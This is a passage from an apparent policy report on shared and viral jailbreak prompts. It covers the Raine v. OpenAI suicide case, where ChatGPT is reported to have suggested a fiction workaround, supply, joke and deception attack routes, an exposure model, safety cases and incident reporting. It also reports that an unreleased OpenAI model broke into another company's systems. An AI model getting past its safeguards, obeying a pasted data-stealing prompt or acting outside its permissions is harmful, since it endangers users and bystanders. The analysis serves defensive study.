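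The doctrine of innocent agency fits an ordinary jailbreak much less well. Whoever wrote DAN didn't choose the questions that other people attached to it, and may not have intended any crime. A user who understands the prompt and uses it to get instructions for fraud makes their own decision, so they are not an innocent agent. People who share prompts are harder to classify. Someone who knows that a prompt steals data and passes it on as a joke may be as responsible as its author, but someone who shares it in good faith may be another innocent agent.

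AI agents complicate this further because they may take steps that neither the prompt's author nor the person running it specified. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, had ruled that a person, not an agentic tool, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, thinks the hard part is working out which person. With a copied prompt, the candidates would include its author and the person who ran it, and the answer might well depend on what each of them knew.

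### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI has argued in court that a user's circumvention of its safeguards helps explain his death. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him on a method and offered to help him write a note, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users.

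In its response that November, OpenAI blamed what it called Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Newser's *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the company cited its rules against using ChatGPT for self-harm and against minors using it without parental consent. The company said the chatbot had given him information about suicide hotlines more than 100 times. It also said he had gotten around the warnings in ways that included claiming he was "building a character".

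The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was accusing Raine of violating its terms by "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". According to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the complaint attributes Raine's death to deliberate design choices, not to a user "jailbreaking" the AI.

Part of the dispute is over his claim to be building a character, which OpenAI treats as evidence that he deliberately got around a safeguard. But *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had given him the idea by saying that it could provide information about suicide for writing or world-building. If so, he gave a reason that ChatGPT had told him it would accept, rather than devising a trick to defeat the safeguard.

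Even if a suicidal teenager fully intended to get past the warnings, that wouldn't settle who was responsible, because he may still be the person the warnings are supposed to protect. Intent is a reasonable basis for banning someone who wants help with fraud, but a poor reason to give less protection to someone at risk of harming themselves.

Product liability law matters as well as OpenAI's terms. In California, misuse generally relieves a manufacturer of responsibility only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Presenting a dangerous request as fiction was already a well-known way around chatbot safeguards by 2025. The same reasoning would apply to a viral jailbreak, which becomes harder for a company to call unforeseeable the more widely people share it, even though each person who uses it may be violating the company's terms.

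Other plaintiffs have used weak safeguards as evidence against OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, alleging among other things that it made unfounded claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that complaints in those cases describe some of its guardrails as easy to circumvent. OpenAI blames users for circumventing its guardrails, but the states treat the ease of doing so as the company's fault.

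The Raine case also shows how private the evidence of intent can be. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that the company told the court about Raine's history of depression and a medication he was taking. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats and that the court needed the full picture. It submitted the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

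The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, joined the case with 11 others. OpenAI supported the move and the Raine side opposed it. The order also paused all the cases until a judge took charge of them. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

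Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families could still argue negligence, and a court would then have to consider whether a reasonable company would have done more about a workaround it already knew people used to get past its safeguards.

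## Threat models when the person running a prompt did not write it

A threat model is a description of who might cause harm, with what knowledge and means, and by what route. In the usual threat model for AI misuse, one attacker wants something prohibited, works out how to get past the safeguards, and uses the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles the most severe risks, has an appendix on safeguards against "malicious users". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes mitigations that keep "threat actors" from misusing dangerous capabilities.

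Once a prompt spreads, the person who runs it may lack its author's skill and may not want to harm anyone. Harm can then occur in three ways, called supply, joke and deception in this section.

### Supply, joke and deception

In the supply route, a skilled author provides a prompt to novices who want to do harm and couldn't have written it themselves. The author may be a hobbyist showing off, or may share the novices' aims. A group can also supply its own members without using social media. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks.

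A common way to measure safeguards is by how much effort it takes to break them, but this measure is less informative when people can copy a working prompt. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Only the prompt's author has to spend that money, so if 1,000 people use a $300 jailbreak, the cost averages 30 cents each.

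Computer Weekly reports that testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once found universal jailbreaks in minutes but needed several hours on later models, though every system they tested was vulnerable to some sort of bypass. The extra hours delay only the first person to find a jailbreak, since everyone after that can paste it in a few seconds.

When a prompt spreads as a joke, nobody intends the harm. It may fall on the person who ran the prompt, as with the restored photos, or on a bystander whose picture someone edits for a laugh. Bans and identity checks achieve little here because they work by deterring people, and these people don't know they are doing anything they should avoid. Most of the protection comes from checking the finished output.

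In the deception route, an attacker writes a prompt that harms whoever runs it, for instance by sending their personal details to the attacker. The victim may paste the prompt, click a link that enters it, or own an agent that encounters and runs it.

Tricking a user into pasting a prompt also bypasses a defence against prompt injection. The instruction hierarchy gives text from a web page less authority than the user's message, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resists injections much better than its predecessor. But a pasted prompt arrives as the user's message, so the model would have to infer that the user doesn't want what the message requests. A simpler protection is to ask for confirmation before sending personal information anywhere, which doesn't require judging who wrote the request.

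### A model of exposure and delay

A rough calculation shows how these routes respond to a delay in blocking a prompt. It needs three quantities:

- *N* is the number of times people run the prompt before the developer blocks it.
- *s* is the success rate, the share of runs that produce prohibited output.
- *h* is the share of runs by people who are seeking harm.

The number of prohibited outputs is *N* × *s*. The number of successful deliberate misuses is *N* × *s* × *h*.

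The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people run a prompt 1,000 times on the first day and the number doubles each day after that. After four days the total is 1,000 + 2,000 + 4,000 + 8,000, or 15,000 runs. Suppose also that the prompt works 20% of the time and that one in 10,000 people who run it intends harm.

| | Block after four days | Block after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 15,000 | 127,000 |
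| Prohibited outputs | 3,000 | 25,400 |
| Expected deliberate misuses | 0.3 | About 2.5 |
| Chance of at least one deliberate misuse | 26% | 92% |

Blocking three days later multiplies both counts by more than eight. Reducing the success rate also helps, but one extra day of doubling offsets the benefit of halving that rate. At a success rate of 10%, a block after seven days allows 12,700 prohibited outputs, while at 20%, a block after six days allows 12,600.

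For disturbing images, the total number of outputs is what matters. A gruesome picture upsets whoever sees it, whatever they wanted, so *h* is irrelevant. For weapons, the number of deliberate misuses matters much more, because nobody dies unless someone acts on the answer. A person who was trying to get a joke and stumbles on part of a nerve agent recipe will almost certainly close the window. The last row of the table is probably the most useful for weapons, because a single success could be a disaster.

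A general-purpose jailbreak can cause harm through both deliberate misuse and ordinary unwanted outputs. In the model, there are 10,000 successful outputs for every deliberate misuse, so deliberate misuse is the larger problem only if each case does more than about 10,000 times the damage of an ordinary unwanted output. Help with a biological weapon easily exceeds that threshold, but help with a rude poem doesn't, even when the request is malicious.

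The misuse formula gives the wrong answer for the deception route because it leaves out the prompt author's intent. People who run a data-stealing prompt aren't seeking harm, so *h* is zero and the formula predicts no misuse, although every successful run has a victim. A defender should use the total number of successful runs instead, as with the images.

### Where the model fails

The number of runs can't keep doubling for long. On these assumptions, the total would pass eight billion on day 23, about one run for every person alive. A real trend slows down as people get bored, so delay in the first few days does more harm than delay later.

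The model also holds *h* constant. If a joke reaches a general audience and *h* falls, the model overstates the extra misuse from waiting. Someone seeking harm is likely to retry, so an expected 2.5 misuses might mean one person succeeding several times.

The 20% success rate is high for dangerous requests to the best current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical weapon. In November 2026 that chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At 1.4%, the 127,000 runs would produce about 1,800 prohibited outputs and 0.18 expected misuses. But Gray Swan averages over many attacks, some from public competitions, so a particular viral prompt could succeed more or less often.

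Blocking a prompt doesn't end the exposure either, because people rewrite blocked prompts. If people kept running variants at the seventh day's rate of 64,000 a day and 2% of those runs worked, they would still produce 1,280 prohibited outputs a day.

The largest simplification is to treat each output as one unit of harm. A picture posted under a stranger's photo can reach thousands of viewers, while one answer about a weapon may be useless without dozens of others.

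### A safety case that allows for shared jailbreaks

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a paper with several authors from AISI, has the most fully developed treatment of that last problem. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could, without safeguards, help novices cause large-scale harm.

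Clymer and colleagues distinguish the person who finds a jailbreak from the person who misuses it. They write that far more people start looking for ways around the safeguards after release. These people may not intend misuse, but they may share what they find, and novices may then use it.

The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An "attempt" means more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm. Its definition of a universal jailbreak requires a method that is automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, which makes it easy to copy, and answers that match what unrestricted access would give.

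The developer pays a team of testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long the safeguards hold them up. It then works out how the added time changes a novice's chance of success. If *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading safeguards for all *r* of them, then:

*p*<sub>with</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>without</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

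Here *p* is the probability of success after a given time, with or without safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and would ask for two a day. Without safeguards, that takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 90 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 120 days as a novice without safeguards has after 30. Someone willing to spend only two months would give up before finishing.

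A working universal jailbreak from a forum reduces the 90 days to almost nothing. The novice can now finish within the time they were willing to spend, without becoming any more skilled or determined. Anyone who doesn't know about the forum post will think the safeguards are as strong as before. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the testers to keep working after release, and to search social media and even black markets for jailbreaks as a novice would.

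The hypothetical developer also pays people to report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It adds every jailbreak it finds to its training data and updates both the model and its filters every 24 hours. The paper assumes that a novice can't make good use of more than three answers a day, so even a perfect jailbreak would yield only about three useful answers before the next update, if the update works.

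If the estimated risk is still on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve its safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The simulated risk took three months to cross the limit, so responding within a month was fast enough.

The three-month figure depends on example settings and on an assumption that is doubtful for a viral prompt. Clymer and colleagues assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt the harm, or when, but publicity could well change both. In their formula, risk is proportional to the number of attempts, so more attempts would make the limit arrive sooner.

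They acknowledge that a month is too slow for harms that take only a few days, and that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can do serious damage. An ordinary viral prompt is an extreme example of both problems, because a disturbing picture does its harm within seconds of a single request. Their argument also excludes unwitting runners by definition, since none of them spends two weeks on an attempt. The argument is about large-scale harm, so this omission isn't a flaw, but a developer couldn't use the argument to show that a consumer chatbot is safe for someone who copies a joke.

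In its other work too, UK AISI mostly tests how hard it is for someone to bypass safeguards deliberately. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, one of its researchers describes two years of finding universal jailbreaks and working with developers to fix them, including on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes misuse safeguards more broadly, as technical measures that prevent users from "eliciting harmful information or actions". Read literally, that includes a person who elicits something by accident.

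### What the companies' frameworks cover

The largest developers publish frameworks for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, as a voluntary framework for "catastrophic risks". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) addresses "severe risks" from a model's high-impact capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, counts harm as severe if, for example, a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

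Cases where someone else supplies the prompt fit these frameworks well. One of OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical risk covers models that give novices meaningful help to create a known threat. That definition applies whether or not the novice wrote the prompt. Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons says the safeguards have to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model.

 

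Anthropic's standard for persistent attackers has little to do with someone who pastes a prompt once as a joke. The definitions of severe harm also have little to do with this case, unless the joke produces something catastrophic. Thousands of people seeing a gruesome picture is a real harm, but it is far less severe than 50 deaths.

Cases of deception are harder to classify. In its preparations for Astra, OpenAI names two pathways to severe cyber harm: malicious actors using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. When a deceived person runs an attacker's prompt, the user isn't malicious and the model is following the user's instructions. OpenAI could reasonably say that the attacker is using the model through the victim, but its stricter treatment of higher-risk accounts would still apply to the victim's account, not the attacker's.

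OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and has a round-the-clock rapid-response programme. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began revising its Preparedness Framework in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI is revising the framework because of what powerful models can do, so a new section on people who copy prompts seems unlikely.

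Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) comes closest to addressing viral prompts. It says the company looks for misuse of its consumer products by asking for user feedback, studying logs for new patterns of use, and watching social media. Those methods would suit all three routes, but Google describes the target as misuse, and a person who asks Gemini to restore a photo isn't misusing it.

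Efforts to rank jailbreaks have the same emphasis. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A widely copied prompt that gives an attacker no new capability would probably rank low under both this system and Anthropic's draft scale.

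Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes a more useful distinction. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities and tells the developer before the public. It classes most other weaknesses in safeguards as "behavioral flaws", a category that includes threats to users' wellbeing. The photo-restoration prompt would probably belong in this category, which would mean the policy recognizes harm to people who run a prompt unknowingly but treats it as less urgent.

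### Whether anyone would record the event

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The restored photos, SupremacyAGI and the Grok trend would not meet that definition. A jailbreak supplied to a novice would count only after the novice had used it to cause a catastrophe.

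The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including one death, serious harm to one person's health, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The accompanying code of practice counts mental as well as physical harm to health. A frightening picture would rarely qualify, but a copied prompt that led to a psychiatric emergency might. A prompt that undressed a real person in a photo or stole personal data could qualify as a breach of the rules on fundamental rights.

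Someone also has to notice the connection. OpenAI says it can learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators or the press. It then investigates and decides whether the law requires a report. Its internal plan covers more kinds of incident than the law does, so the company may have a good record of a viral prompt even if no outsider ever sees that record.

Public incident databases have much wider definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses involving an AI system, and the OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. Both could record the restored photos. But they depend heavily on press coverage, and an entry that describes a trend as one event can't show whether 500 people ran the prompt or 500,000. They would also miss most deceived runners, who don't know anything happened.

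*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, which could fill part of this gap because they don't require anyone to have been harmed yet. Its examples of harm include bad mental health advice and intimate images made without consent, so the proposal clearly isn't limited to catastrophes. If the reports also included the developer's estimates of *N* and *s*, outsiders could compare one viral prompt with another.

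### The case for ignoring most viral prompts

Most viral prompts are trivial, and few people can recognise a dangerous jailbreak. When these specialists investigate a chatbot claiming to be a god, they have less time for methods that a terrorist group could use. The skilled attackers who matter most may never post their prompts, so watching TikTok won't find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre support public programmes for reporting bypasses, but warn that sorting and managing the reports could take considerable effort.

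For weapons, this argument is mostly right. A prompt that makes a chatbot produce nonsense is no use to a terrorist, however many people share it. A developer that ranked threats by the number of posts about them would use its time badly.

It is much weaker for harms that need no attacker. In the invented example, a seven-day delay produced 25,400 prohibited pictures, and a team that stopped every skilled attacker would have prevented none of them. The remedies, such as making a chatbot ask for a missing photo, don't require the same experts either.

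Even a developer that cares only about skilled attackers has a reason to deal with a popular jailbreak quickly. If its monitoring flags all 127,000 runs, reviewers have to search through them to find the dozen or so by people seeking harm. Blocking the jailbreak after four days would leave them 15,000 flagged runs to review, including one or two by someone seeking harm.
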